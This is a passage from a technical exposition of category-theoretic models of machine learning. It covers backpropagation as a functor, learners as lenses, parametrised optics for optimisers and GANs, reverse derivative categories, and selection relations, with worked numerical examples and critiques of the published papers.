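Dependent lenses use the original input on the way back, and the type of the response depends on f(x). If f is random, there is no single f(x) to determine that type, so dependent lenses in this basic form assume deterministic functions. Optics allow random and quantum processes but fix the response type. A model of a game with chance events and different legal moves in different positions would need both randomness and varying response types. Gavranović points to several attempts at a common framework, including work on "dependent optics" by Vertechi and on "fibre optics" by Braithwaite and colleagues.

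## Backpropagation as a functor

Suppose two teams have each built a layer of a neural network and a rule for training it on examples. Joining the training rules is harder than joining the layers, because the data only pair inputs to the first layer with correct outputs of the second. We can make examples for the second layer by running the first and pairing its output with the correct answer. The first layer has no such examples, because the data don't include correct values for its output. Fong and colleagues solve this in *Backprop as Functor* by having each layer also compute a target for the layer before it. They circulated the paper in 2017 and presented it in 2019 at LICS, a conference on logic in computer science.

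### Learners and requests

A learner from A to B consists of a set P of parameters and three functions:

- the implementation I, from P × A to B, computes an output from a parameter and an input;
- the update U, from P × A × B to P, takes a parameter, an input and a target, and returns a new parameter;
- the request r, from P × A × B to A, takes the same three things and returns a target for whatever supplied the input.

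Any three functions of these types make a learner, even if the update ignores the target. A single learner is trained without using its request, which matters only when another learner comes before it.

Suppose a learner (P, I, U, r) from A to B comes before a learner (Q, J, V, s) from B to C. The composite has parameters P × Q. Given parameters p and q, an input a and a target c, it first computes the intermediate value b = I(p, a) and the second learner's request b′ = s(q, b, c). Then it has

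- output: J(q, b)
- new parameters: U(p, a, b′) and V(q, b, c)
- request: r(p, a, b′)

Take two layers that each multiply their input by a parameter, first p·x and then q·y. Let p = 2, q = 3 and x = 1, with a target of 5 and a step size of 0.1. The error is half the square of the difference between output and target. For a layer with parameter w, input x and target t, gradient descent gives the update w − 0.1·x·(wx − t), and the request is x − w·(wx − t). The forward run gives 2 and then 6. The calculation then starts from the second layer:

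| | Input | Output | Target | New parameter | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer (q = 3) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 − 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 2.8 | 2 − 3 × 1 = −1 |
| First layer (p = 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 − 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 1.7 | 1 − 2 × 3 = −5 |

The second layer computes its request of −1 with the old q, and this request becomes the first layer's target. An algorithm that updated q to 2.8 first would be different, because the request would then be 0.32 and p would become 1.832.

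In this example, the request moves the second layer's input in the right direction but much too far, from 2 to −1. The best input would have been 5/3. An input of −1 would give an output of −3, which is further from 5 than the original 6. The request is therefore not literally the input that the learner would have preferred to receive, as it is often described, or a corrected input that would reduce the error, as Fong and colleagues interpret it. For a layer that multiplies by q, the request makes the error worse whenever q² is greater than 2.

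A tenth of the change would give a much better input, since an input of 1.7 leads to an output of 5.1. But the first layer would then be only 0.3 away from its target instead of 3, and p would fall to 1.97 instead of 1.7. So the request has to use the full derivative, even when this makes it a bad input. Deep dreaming, a technique that alters a picture until a network classifies it as, for example, a cat, needs better inputs. Cruttwell and colleagues model it as gradient descent on the picture with an adjustable learning rate.

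### The theorem

We can check the table by differentiating the whole network at once. Its error is E = ½(qpx − 5)², so

- ∂E/∂p = (6 − 5) × 3 × 1 = 3, and p becomes 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7;
- ∂E/∂q = (6 − 5) × 2 × 1 = 2, and q becomes 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.8;
- ∂E/∂x = (6 − 5) × 3 × 2 = 6, and the request is 1 − 6 = −5.

These are the numbers that the two layers produced separately, and the theorem of Fong and colleagues generalises this agreement. Fix a step size ε > 0 and a differentiable error function e(x, y), where x is an output and y a target. Assume that for each x, the derivative ∂e/∂x is an invertible function of y from ℝ to ℝ. For a differentiable parametrised function I, let E be the sum of the errors of its outputs. Then the learner for I has

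- update: p − ε∇ₚE
- request: fₐ(∇ₐE)

where ∇ₚE and ∇ₐE are the gradients with respect to the parameters and the input, and fₐ inverts ∂e/∂x at the input a, one coordinate at a time. The theorem states that this translation is a monoidal functor from Para, the category of differentiable parametrised functions, to Learn, the category of learners. (Para is also the name of the general construction that adds parameters to the arrows of a category.)

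The translation is a monoidal functor, so it respects both composing functions and placing them side by side. Respecting side-by-side placement depends on adding the two functions' errors, E₁ and E₂. Changing a parameter of the first function doesn't affect E₂, so each function can train on its own targets. If we multiplied the errors instead, each function's update would depend on the other's error.

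The functor uses the same step size ε for every function. Two learners with step sizes of 0.1 and 0.2 still compose, but the composite learner does not perform gradient descent on the whole network with a single step size.

### Why the error function has to be invertible

Backpropagation passes derivatives back, but a learner accepts only targets. The second layer therefore has to encode a derivative as a target from which the first layer can recover it when computing its own error. In the example, the intermediate value is 2, and the derivative of the whole network's error with respect to it is 3. The derivative of half the squared error is the value minus the target, so the second layer sends back the target −1. The first layer computes 2 − (−1) = 3 and, following the chain rule, multiplies it by its own derivative with respect to p, which is x = 1, to obtain the correct gradient.

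The proof uses both properties of an invertible function, that it reaches every value and that it reaches each value only once. If ∂e/∂x missed some values, the layer could not encode those derivatives as targets. With the absolute error |x − y|, for example, the derivative is 1 or −1 wherever it exists, so no target encodes a derivative of 3. Uniqueness matters for the identity learner, which has no parameters and sends its target back unchanged, because the functor preserves identities only if turning a target into a derivative and back recovers the same target.

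The choice of encoding does not affect training. The error ¼(x − y)⁴, for example, has derivative (x − y)³. The network's output is still 1 above its target, and 1³ = 1, so the derivative at the intermediate value is again 3. The request is now 2 − ∛3 ≈ 0.56 instead of −1, but the first layer cubes the difference between 2 and 0.56, gets 3, and updates p to 1.7 as before.

Fong and colleagues also mention e(x, y) = xy, which they call rather strange as an error function. Here ∂e/∂x = y, so the derivative and its encoding are the same number. Suppose we replace the second layer's target, 5, with 1, the derivative of the original error at the network's output. The layer then sends back 3, and the parameters again become 2.8 and 1.7. With this error function, the implementation and request for fixed parameters are the forward and backward maps of the derivative lens.

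The condition excludes cross-entropy, a standard error function for classification. Cross-entropy compares a target with an output between 0 and 1, and its derivative is undefined at 0 and 1. Fong and colleagues acknowledge this exclusion, but point out that the construction still works if every relevant value stays strictly between 0 and 1. That restriction is severe because their functor uses the same error function between layers as at the end. Cross-entropy is undefined for the intermediate value of 2 in our example, since the formula contains ln(1 − x).

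Cruttwell and colleagues object that the 2017 paper does not justify the condition and that machine learning practice has no such constraint. Their functor adds only the backward pass. They treat the loss as one more component at the end of the network, and the backward wires carry derivatives, so no layer has to invert anything.

### What functoriality guarantees

For one training step, updating the whole network gives the same parameters as updating each layer on the example it receives. This also holds over many steps if the layers run forwards again and compute new requests after each step. The guarantee does not cover training one layer to completion on its own. If the first layer kept training on the input 1 and the target −1, p would approach −1. With q = 2.8, the network would then output −2.8, and the error would rise from 0.5 to about 30.

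Functoriality also does not guarantee that training succeeds. With the step size of 0.1, the new output is 2.8 × 1.7 = 4.76, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.03. With a step size of 1, q becomes 1 and p becomes −1, so the output is −1 and the error rises to 18. The equation between the whole and its parts holds in both cases, so convergence needs separate assumptions about the step size and the function.

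The theorem also covers sharing a parameter between layers. We can treat the parameter as a learner with no input, whose output goes to both layers. Suppose both layers multiply their input by w = 2, the first input is x = 1, and the target is 5. The output is 4, and each layer sends the shared parameter a request of 4. The copying learner adds the two requests and subtracts the original value, which gives 4 + 4 − 2 = 6. The parameter then moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 6 and becomes 2.4. Differentiating ½(w²x − 5)² with respect to w gives −4 at w = 2, which leads to the same update.

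The original statement, however, contains a mistake about when two parametrised functions count as the same. It is convenient to treat some of them as the same because bracketing a chain of learners differently also brackets their parameter sets differently. Fong and colleagues identify two parametrised functions if a differentiable bijection between their parameter sets matches their outputs. Cruttwell and colleagues point out that the functor can send two functions identified in this way to different learners.

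A change of scale shows the problem. The functions p·x and ½p′·x count as the same arrow because setting p′ = 2p makes their outputs equal. With x = 1 and a target of −1, gradient descent takes p from 2 to 1.7, but it takes p′ from 4 to 3.85, which corresponds to p = 1.925. So the functor sends two descriptions of the same arrow to different learners. Identifying functions only when their parameters differ by a reordering avoids this, since gradient descent treats reordered parameters alike. Cruttwell and colleagues instead keep the functions separate and record the changes of parameter between them. They call the problem small, and it is easy to repair, but it arises because the path of gradient descent depends on the units in which we measure the parameters.

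### Learners as lenses

A learner looks like a lens, with the implementation as get and the request as put. *Lenses and Learners* (Fong and Johnson, 2019) makes the relationship exact in both directions. A lens whose forward and backward types agree is a learner whose parameter set has only one element, so there is nothing to update. Conversely, any learner from A to B gives a lens from P × A to B, whose get is the implementation and whose put returns the new parameter and the request. For the first layer in the example, get(2, 1) = 2, and putting −1 into (2, 1) gives (1.7, −5).

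These lenses don't compose directly, because the first ends in B while the second has its own parameters and so starts from Q × B. Fong and Johnson solve this with symmetric lenses, which database researchers use when two systems share some information but each also holds some that the other lacks. A symmetric lens has a common source with two views. Here the source is P × A, and the views are A and B. Editing the view in A replaces the input and keeps the parameter fixed, as in Bancilhon and Spyratos's constant-complement policy. Editing the view in B trains the learner. For example, replacing the input 1 with 4 changes (2, 1) to (2, 4), while replacing the output 2 with −1 changes (2, 1) to (1.7, −5). Fong and Johnson prove that this translation is a monoidal functor from learners to symmetric lenses, and that it sends different learners to different symmetric lenses.

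The database laws can also be stated again, because a request has the same type as an input. GetPut requires that training change nothing when the output already equals the target. Gradient descent with squared error satisfies it, since the gradient is then zero. PutGet requires the new parameter, applied to the requested input, to give exactly the target. The first layer fails this badly, since 1.7 × (−5) = −8.5 and its target was −1. Fong and Johnson consider PutGet too strong for practical learning, which proceeds in small steps. They suggest that such laws could still guide the design of algorithms that people can reason about, but they don't derive an algorithm from the laws.

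Their functor uses a looser notion of sameness for learners, which can merge parameters that behave identically. In *Learners are Almost Free Compact Closed*, Riley (2025) proposes another notion of sameness, based on sliding maps along a learner's memories. Riley treats a learner as an optic with a second memory, the parameter, which passes from the backward half to the next forward half. Maps can slide along either memory.

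This makes the definition symmetric, so exchanging a learner's two halves gives another learner, called its dual. The dual of the first layer stores both a parameter and an input, initially (2, 1). It receives the target −1 and outputs the request −5. If the next input is 4, it stores (1.7, 4) and returns 1.7 × 4 = 6.8. Taking the dual twice gives a learner that runs one training example behind the original, but Riley counts the two as the same. Riley also defines learners that bend a wire backwards, as one would to draw a feedback loop. Bending a wire back and then forwards again should give a straight wire, but it adds a one-step delay, and under Riley's definition the result is not the same as a straight wire. Riley can remove this delay only by imposing extra equations. It is still an open question whether the dual of a neuron has any use in training.

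### Is the theorem only the chain rule?

The theorem arguably restates the chain rule in more elaborate language. Fong and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that the proof "amounts to observing that the chain rule is functorial". The updates for a neural network are the standard ones, which engineers were already computing layer by layer. The paper also connects composition with the speed of backpropagation, but equality in Learn is equality of functions. It does not distinguish a program that stores an intermediate value from one that recomputes it, so it can't establish a speed-up.

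The definition of a learner adds to the chain rule by specifying what a training rule needs before it can be joined to another, even if the rule uses no derivatives. One could put a layer that learns by looking up stored examples before a layer that learns by gradient descent, provided that both can handle the same targets. But the category guarantees only that such a mixture is a learner, not that its updates reduce any error.

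The categorical version of backpropagation isolates the structure that the chain rule needs. Cruttwell and colleagues use reverse derivative categories, in which every arrow has a backward map that satisfies seven axioms. One of these is the reverse chain rule, which ensures that mapping arrows to lenses preserves composition. The axioms do not involve limits, distances or real numbers, so they also apply to Boolean circuits, whose wires carry only 0 or 1.

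One can write a Boolean circuit as a polynomial, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The AND gate is x₁x₂, and its backward map sends a response v to (x₂v, x₁v). At the input (1, 0) with v = 1, this gives (0, 1). The result correctly identifies the second bit as the one that matters, since flipping it would change the output from 0 to 1, while flipping the first would leave the output at 0. The arrows have to be polynomials rather than functions, because x² and x agree on 0 and 1 but have different derivatives, 0 and 1. The usual definition of a derivative as a limit does not apply here, but the chain rule still works.

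The CyberCat Institute's *Autodiff through function types* (2026) uses the same structure to interpret automatically differentiated programs. Each function becomes a dependent lens with an additive backward map, and lens composition describes how the forward and backward passes interact. The paper shows that the idea remains useful within the programme, but it is not independent evidence for the idea.

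The sceptic is therefore mostly right about the 2017 theorem as a result about ordinary neural networks. The reply depends mainly on the later version, which extends the chain rule to settings where ordinary calculus does not apply and drops the invertibility condition. Backpropagation does not require that condition, which the 2017 theorem needed because its construction sends targets backwards.

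## Parametrised optics: models, optimisers and controllers in one form

The functor of Fong and colleagues turns a parametrised function into a learner, using the same error function and parameter update rule across the whole network. Switching from plain gradient descent to another optimiser therefore requires a different functor. Cruttwell and colleagues separate these choices by giving a lens an extra port through which parameters enter and corrections to them leave. The port comes from the Para construction, which can add parameters to the arrows of any monoidal category.

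### The Para construction

For a monoidal category C, Para(C) has the same objects as C. An arrow from X to Y is a pair (M, f), where M is an object of parameters and f is an arrow of C from M ⊗ X to Y. For example, one layer of a network might multiply its input by a weight, f(w, x) = wx, and the next might add a bias, g(b, y) = y + b. Both are parametrised maps from ℝ to ℝ.

If f has parameters M and g has parameters N, their composite has parameters N ⊗ M and works as follows:

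(n, m, x) ↦ g(n, f(m, x))

The two layers therefore compose to wx + b, with parameters (b, w). Composition collects parameters without merging them, even when they have the same type. An arrow has no parameters when M is the unit object I.

A reparametrisation attaches a map r: M′ → M to the parameter port, replacing f(m, x) with f(r(m′), x). For example, if a recipe's parameter is an oven temperature in Celsius, attaching the Fahrenheit-to-Celsius conversion gives the same recipe with a Fahrenheit setting. A map from I to M picks out one value, so attaching it fixes the parameter and removes the port. This turns a network's architecture into a particular trained network. *Categorification of Chemical Reactions* (2026) uses Para to distinguish the two, because a single arrow in Para represents everything an architecture can compute, regardless of training.

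Different bracketings of a chain also bracket its parameters differently, so composition in Para is associative only up to a reversible reparametrisation, which makes Para a bicategory. Side-by-side composition raises a similar problem. Suppose two rows of two boxes have parameters M then N in the first row and M′ then N′ in the second. Reading by rows collects the parameters as (N, M, N′, M′), but reading by columns collects them as (N, N′, M, M′), so the interchange law holds only up to reordering. Capucci and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the order makes no difference, although they admit that such categories are rare in practice. nLab describes the general case as folklore, meaning that specialists accept it without citing a published proof.

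Fong and colleagues introduced the name Para for a construction on differentiable functions, and Gavranović's *Compositional Deep Learning* (2019) generalised it. According to nLab, the construction had already appeared under another name in 2012, in work by Hermida and Tennent. Capucci and colleagues extended it to actegories, in which parameters come from one category and data from another, with a rule for attaching parameters to data. In *Constructing triple categories of cybernetic processes*, Capucci and Myers (2023) use this to put controllers and "plants", the control engineer's word for what controllers act on, in separate categories.

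### A box with three open sides

Applying Para to optics gives parametrised optics. A parametrised optic from (X, X′) to (Y, Y′) has a pair of parameter types (P, P′), a residual M and two maps:

- a forward map from P ⊗ X to M ⊗ Y;
- a backward map from M ⊗ Y′ to P′ ⊗ X′.

A parametrised optic can be drawn as a box. The input X enters on the left and the output Y leaves on the right. A response Y′ then enters on the right, and a response X′ to the original input leaves on the left. The parameter P enters at the top, and the response P′ to it leaves there too. The residual is a wire inside the box that carries memory from the forward half to the backward half. The left and right sides connect to the environment, which includes any neighbouring boxes, and the top connects to the controller.

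In slides for their founding paper, Capucci and colleagues label the ports for four kinds of system:

| System | Response to the output | Parameter | Response to the parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Gradient | Weights | Gradient |
| Game | Payoffs | Strategies | Individual payoffs |
| Variational inference | Observation | Model parameters | Errors |
| Reinforcement learning | Value of the output | Policy | Value of the policy |

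Later work has kept to the form of parametrised optics. *Categorical Models in Control Theory & Reinforcement Learning* (Rodríguez Sakamoto, 2025) uses them to represent the agents, models and environments of reinforcement learning. *Diegetic Representation of Feedback in Open Games* (Capucci, 2023) represents feedback to game players in almost exactly the same way as feedback to gradient-based learners.

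Since the top port carries information both ways, a reparametrisation of an optic must be an optic too, with a backward map for the response. This explains the trouble with units in the 2017 theorem. If we rewrite p as ½p′, the forward map halves p′ and the backward map halves the gradient, so a step of gradient descent moves p a quarter as far.

### Model, loss, learning rate and optimiser

Cruttwell and colleagues build a supervised learning system from four parts, each a lens or parametrised lens. The survey *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024) uses the same parts.

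- The model is a parametrised function together with its derivative, which a functor supplies.
- The loss takes a prediction y as its input and the correct answer t as its parameter, and returns ½(y − t)².
- The learning rate ends the process. It accepts the loss and returns a number, usually a constant −ε.
- The optimiser sits on the model's parameter port and turns corrections into new parameters.

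Suppose the model is wx + b, with w = 2, b = 1, x = 3, a correct answer of 5 and ε = 0.05. The forward run goes down this table and the backward run comes back up:

| Part | Output | Response received | Response to its parameter | Response to its input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by w | 6 | −0.1 | −0.1 × 3 = −0.3 | −0.1 × 2 = −0.2 |
| Add b | 7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Loss | 2 | −0.05 | −0.05 × (5 − 7) = 0.1 | −0.05 × (7 − 5) = −0.1 |
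| Learning rate | none | none | none | −0.05 |

The optimiser adds the corrections to the parameters, so w becomes 1.7 and b becomes 0.9. The next output is 6 and the loss falls from 2 to 0.5. The system discards the corrections to the input and to the correct answer. (Cruttwell and colleagues print the loss's two responses in the wrong order, but their formula for the whole training step is right.) The correct answer enters through the top port, where parameters such as weights enter, but we wouldn't normally call training labels a controller, so what enters there doesn't always come from an agent.

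Capucci and colleagues put the learning rate inside the optimiser instead. Their gradient-descent lens has

- forward map: p ↦ p
- backward map: (p, g) ↦ p − αg

Here the response at the end of the network is 1, so the gradients are 6 for w and 2 for b. With α = 0.05, the new parameters are again 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. A constant factor can move between the two places because multiplying a response by a number multiplies every earlier response by the same number.

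Each placement allows something the other doesn't. A learning rate in the optimiser can differ between parameters, while one at the end can depend on the loss. Cruttwell and colleagues suggest −ε times the loss L as one possibility. By the chain rule, this is gradient descent on ½L², so changing the loss would have the same effect.

The gradient-descent lens receives a gradient but returns a parameter, so two of these lenses can't run in sequence. If we composed them anyway, the outer lens would treat the new weight of 1.7 as a gradient and return 2 − 0.05 × 1.7 = 1.915. A simple program would allow this because weights and gradients are both real numbers. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* attributes the apparent possibility of such compositions to the lack of dependent types.

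Deep dreaming uses the same parts to change an input, moving the optimiser from the parameter port to the input port and keeping the weights fixed. In the example, the input changes from 3 to 2.8 and the output from 7 to 6.6. To strengthen a network's response to a chosen class, Cruttwell and colleagues replace the squared error with a loss equal to the score for that class, and use a positive learning rate.

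They also implemented the framework as a small Python library. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they report accuracy comparable to that of the same model in Keras, a deep learning library. This supports the correctness of the construction, but one wouldn't expect the categorical version to learn better, since both programs implement the same model.

### Optimisers with memory

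Many optimisers use earlier gradients as well as the current one. Cruttwell and colleagues give these optimisers a state S alongside the parameter. The forward map takes a state and a parameter and outputs the parameter the model will use, while the backward map returns a new state and a new parameter.

For momentum, the state s is the previous change. With a constant γ between 0 and 1, the lens has

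- forward map: (s, p) ↦ p
- backward map: (s, p, g) ↦ (s′, p + s′), where s′ = γs − αg

Nesterov momentum has the same backward map as momentum, but its forward map sends (s, p) to p + γs. The model therefore runs at the point to which the previous change would carry the parameter, and the gradient is computed there. In plain gradient descent and momentum, the forward map only passes the parameter to the model, so the paper uses Nesterov momentum to show why an optimiser needs to be a lens.

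We can compare the three on a second step of the example. With an initial state of zero, the first step is the same for all of them, giving w = 1.7 and b = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the second step gives:

| Optimiser | (w, b) used by the model | Gradients | New (w, b) | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1.7, 0.9) | (3, 1) | (1.55, 0.85) | 5.5 |
| Momentum | (1.7, 0.9) | (3, 1) | (1.28, 0.76) | 4.6 |
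| Nesterov momentum | (1.43, 0.81) | (0.3, 0.1) | (1.415, 0.805) | 5.05 |

Momentum overshoots the correct answer of 5. Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the previous change would lead, and the error there is almost zero, so it adds very little to that change. One step on one example doesn't show that Nesterov momentum is the better optimiser in general.

The published formula for momentum has −γs where the usual one has +γs. This looks like a mistake, because the minus sign makes each change partly cancel the previous one. The minus sign also conflicts with the Nesterov forward map, which moves ahead in the direction of +γs. The extended version of the paper, *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses*, has the same formula.

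Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, keeps a running average m of the gradients and another, v, of their squares:

- m′ = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. At step t, Adam corrects this by dividing m′ by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v′ by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which gives m̂ and v̂. It then changes the parameter to p − αm̂/(δ + √v̂), where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by 10 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 10, so the step hardly changes. A learning rate at the end of the network therefore has almost no effect on the size of Adam's steps, and Adam needs its own rate, α.

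The lens for Adam also needs fixing. Cruttwell and colleagues use t in the formula but leave it out of the state, and they store m̂ and v̂ where Adam stores m′ and v′. If the gradient stays at g and β₁ = 0.9, the bias-corrected average at the second step should be g, but storing m̂ makes it about 5.3g. Storing m′, v′ and t fixes the problem, and the result is still a lens.

### Gradients in place of requests

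The older learners are also parametrised lenses, but they return a new parameter and a request. In the first step of the example, the value between the two layers is 6, and the gradient of the loss there is 2. A learner using squared error would send back the target 6 − 2 = 4, whereas Cruttwell and colleagues' version sends back the gradient, 2, so a layer's definition doesn't depend on the error function.

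Separating the parts makes them easier to exchange but doesn't make the category more expressive. A learner can also use momentum if its parameter set contains the pairs (s, p) and its implementation ignores s. The newer functor also does less than the old one. Cruttwell and colleagues point out that the model with its derivative is "not yet sufficient to do machine learning", because it takes a change in the output and returns a change in the parameter, so someone still has to attach the other three parts. In return, a single theorem about the backward pass covers every choice of loss and optimiser.

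### Sharing a parameter

Composition keeps parameters separate, so sharing one between two components requires an explicit reparametrisation. Its forward map copies the parameter, p ↦ (p, p), and its backward map adds the gradients from the two components, (p, g₁, g₂) ↦ g₁ + g₂. The addition is the derivative of copying, since a small change in p changes both copies.

Training on several examples at once, known as batching, uses this construction. Place two copies of the model wx + b side by side, with w = 2 and b = 1 shared between them. Let the first example be an input of 3 with correct answer 5, and the second an input of 1 with correct answer 4:

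| Example | Output | Gradient for w | Gradient for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | −1 × 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Sum | | 5 | 1 |

With α = 0.05, w becomes 1.75 and b becomes 0.95. The total loss falls from 2.5 to about 1.57, although the loss on the second example rises from 0.5 to about 0.85. Differentiating the total loss directly gives the same gradients, 5 and 1.

*Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* notes that convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter to every part of an image, also share weights in this sense. Capucci and colleagues also interpret copying in terms of agency, treating two components that share a parameter as decisions of the same player.

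### Two networks that pull in opposite directions

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as pictures. The discriminator gives each sample a score, which should be low for real samples and high for artificial ones. Training adjusts the generator to lower its samples' scores, and the discriminator to widen the gap between the scores of real and artificial samples.

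Capucci and colleagues model a version called the Wasserstein GAN, and describe their model as the first categorical formalisation of the architecture. The discriminator appears twice in their diagram, once after the generator and once after the source of real samples, and a copy map gives both the same parameter. The training signal is the cost of the artificial sample minus the cost of the real one. A gradient-descent lens is attached to the generator's parameter port, and a gradient-ascent lens to the discriminator's.

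A small case shows the mechanism. Let the generator multiply a random number z by p, and let the discriminator multiply a sample by q. With p = 1, z = 2 and q = −0.5, the artificial sample is 2 and costs −1. A real sample of 5 costs −2.5, so the signal is −1 − (−2.5) = 1.5. The responses are:

- from the first copy of the discriminator, 2 for q and −0.5 for the artificial sample;
- from the second copy, −5 for q, since the signal subtracts the cost of the real sample;
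- from the generator, −0.5 × 2 = −1 for p.

The copy map adds 2 and −5 to give −3. With a rate of 0.1, the generator descends to p = 1 − 0.1 × (−1) = 1.1, and its next sample from the same z is 2.2, closer to the real one. The discriminator ascends to q = −0.5 + 0.1 × (−3) = −0.8, which would have widened the original gap from 1.5 to 2.4. Only the optimiser on each network's port determines whether that network ascends or descends.

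The Wasserstein GAN needs a limit on how steeply the discriminator's output can change from one sample to another, which the diagram leaves out. Without this limit, the discriminator in the small case can widen the gap indefinitely by making q more negative. At q = −100, the original gap would be 300. Capucci and colleagues state in a footnote that they ignore this condition. The Wasserstein GAN was also a convenient version to choose. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* acknowledges that it fits because its loss is little more than a subtraction.

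### Derivatives without calculus

All these constructions also work in the reverse derivative categories that Cruttwell and colleagues use in place of calculus. One can add arrows with the same source and target, and every arrow f from A to B has a backward map R[f] from A × B to A. In words, the seven axioms are:

1. The backward map of a sum is the sum of the backward maps.
2. The response to a sum is the sum of the responses.
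3. The identity returns a response unchanged, and a map that selects one of several inputs returns the response to that input and zero to the others.
4. If a map has two outputs, the responses that return through them add.
5. The reverse chain rule holds.
6. The backward map is linear in the response.
7. The order of mixed second derivatives makes no difference.

The third and fourth axioms imply the rule for shared parameters. Copying is a map with two outputs, each of them the identity, so its backward map must add the two values it receives. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* shows that the first five axioms are enough for the training step. They amount to a functor that respects sums and products and turns each arrow into a lens with an additive backward map. The last two axioms concern higher derivatives, which only some optimisers use.

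The axiomatic approach helps even with ordinary networks, because many use ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU is not smooth because it has a corner at zero. The extended paper handles it by adding a function that tests whether a number is positive. The backward map of ReLU then passes the response on if the input was positive and otherwise returns zero.

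For Boolean circuits, the paper recovers a training method that Wilson and Zanasi published in 2020. Let the model be the AND gate pa, where p is an adjustable bit and a is the input. The loss is t + y in arithmetic with 1 + 1 = 0, so it is 1 exactly when the output y differs from the correct answer t. Its derivative is always 1, so a constant learning rate of 1 could flip p even when the output is correct. The learning-rate lens therefore returns the loss itself. With p = 0, a = 1 and t = 1, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. The response to p is a × 1 = 1, and the optimiser changes p to 0 + 1 = 1, which corrects the output. If a were 0, the response would be 0 and p would stay the same, because no value of p could change the output.

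But a construction can satisfy the axioms and still stop being useful. Suppose we batch two copies of the example with a = 1. Each copy returns a response of 1, and the copy map adds them to get 1 + 1 = 0, so the bit doesn't change even though flipping it would correct both outputs. With real numbers, two gradients that agree reinforce each other, but here they cancel. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* points out that GANs fail in this setting for a related reason. Adding 1 to a bit and subtracting 1 from it both flip it, so gradient ascent and gradient descent are the same, and one network can't maximise the objective while the other minimises it.

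## Where the objective enters and how the feedback loop is closed

The model wx + b sends the gradients 6 and 2 out through its parameter port, but nothing in the parametrised optic turns them into new values of w and b. Capucci and colleagues acknowledge this missing feedback mechanism in the founding paper. A modeller has to add an objective, which determines the feedback, and a rule that uses the feedback to set the next parameter values.

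### States and costates

To run, a system needs something to supply its input and respond to its output. A state of (X, X′) is an optic from (I, I) to (X, X′), and a costate is an optic from (X, X′) to (I, I), where I is the unit object, which represents no data. With sets and functions, a state supplies one element of X and discards the response, so it is equivalent to that element.

A costate amounts to a function from X to X′. By definition it has a memory M, a forward map l from X to M ⊗ I and a backward map r from M ⊗ I to X′. Since I adds nothing, l goes from X to M and r from M to X′, so the two compose. Moving l into the backward half gives an equivalent optic that saves x and later returns r(l(x)), so only the composite r∘l matters. Conversely, any function k from X to X′ gives a costate that saves x and returns k(x). No step copies anything, so the argument also works for random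 and quantum processes. The simple description of states needs the extra assumption that the only way to turn something into nothing is to discard it.

Suppose we close both ends of the model wx + b, with the input 3 on the left and the squared error for a correct answer of 5 on the right. Only the parameter port is still open, so the whole system is now a costate of that port. It is the function

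(w, b) ↦ (3e, e), where e = 3w + b − 5

and at (2, 1) it gives the familiar gradients, 6 and 2. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021), in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, call such a pair of a state and a costate a context.

This function contains more information than one run of the system, because it also gives the response to every parameter that the controller didn't choose. Gradient descent uses only the response to the current parameter, but a game player needs the rest of the function to work out what they would have got by moving differently.

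### Where an objective can sit

The programme's models put objectives in several places:

| Place | What the modeller supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand end | A loss | ½(y − 5)² |
| After the loss | The number that starts the backward pass | 1 |
| Right-hand end | A payoff function | Each pair of moves gives a pair of payoffs |
| Optimiser | A sign | p − αg or p + αg |
| Parameter port | A selection relation | Accept only the choice with the highest payoff |

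A loss becomes a costate only when something responds to the number it outputs. In the founding paper, the response comes from a costate that always returns 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to itself. Textbook backpropagation multiplies by this 1 implicitly. The loss and the constant together form a costate that takes a prediction y to y − 5, which is 2 when y is 7. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* describes the learning rate, which can replace the 1, as allowing information to "change direction".

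If we replace 1 with −1, every gradient changes sign. If the optimiser then adds gradients instead of subtracting them, it produces the same parameters as before. We therefore can't tell from the parameters alone whether the system is minimising L or maximising −L, or which component contains the sign. The sign's position matters when components have different objectives, because a sign at the right-hand end affects every component. This is why the two networks in the GAN needed opposite signs on their own ports.

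A payoff function is a costate because it takes the players' moves and returns their payoffs. The household's estimate of what each bank balance is worth is also a costate. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* describes how planning updates this estimate by composing it with an optic. Spivak instead attaches a real-valued potential to each component and leaves the choice of dynamics to a separate "integrator".

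### Selection relations

A selection relation on choices X and outcomes R is a set of pairs (x, k), where x is a choice and k is a function from X to R that gives the outcome of each choice. The agent accepts x under k if (x, k) is in the relation. Since x is a state of (X, R) and k is a costate, the relation specifies which states the agent accepts for each costate. Capucci and colleagues regard it as an abstraction of the agent's "personality" or "goals".

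The standard example is argmax, which accepts x if k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every alternative x′. But an agent need not maximise anything. In *The algebra of predicting agents* (2018), the agents use a fixed-point relation, which accepts x if k(x) = x. Suppose someone forecasts attendance at a free concert, and people dislike crowds, so a forecast of x leads to an attendance of k(x) = 600 − x/2. The fixed-point relation accepts 400, the only forecast that comes true. Argmax would accept only 0, the forecast that maximises attendance, even though 600 people would then come.

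A selection relation can accept several choices or none. Single-valued selection functions, which always return exactly one, have better mathematical properties, but Capucci and colleagues find them less flexible for describing agents.

The Nash product combines two agents who choose independently. Let one agent have the relation ε and choose x, let the other have the relation δ and choose y, and let k(x, y) be the pair of their outcomes. The product ε ⊠ δ accepts (x, y) if

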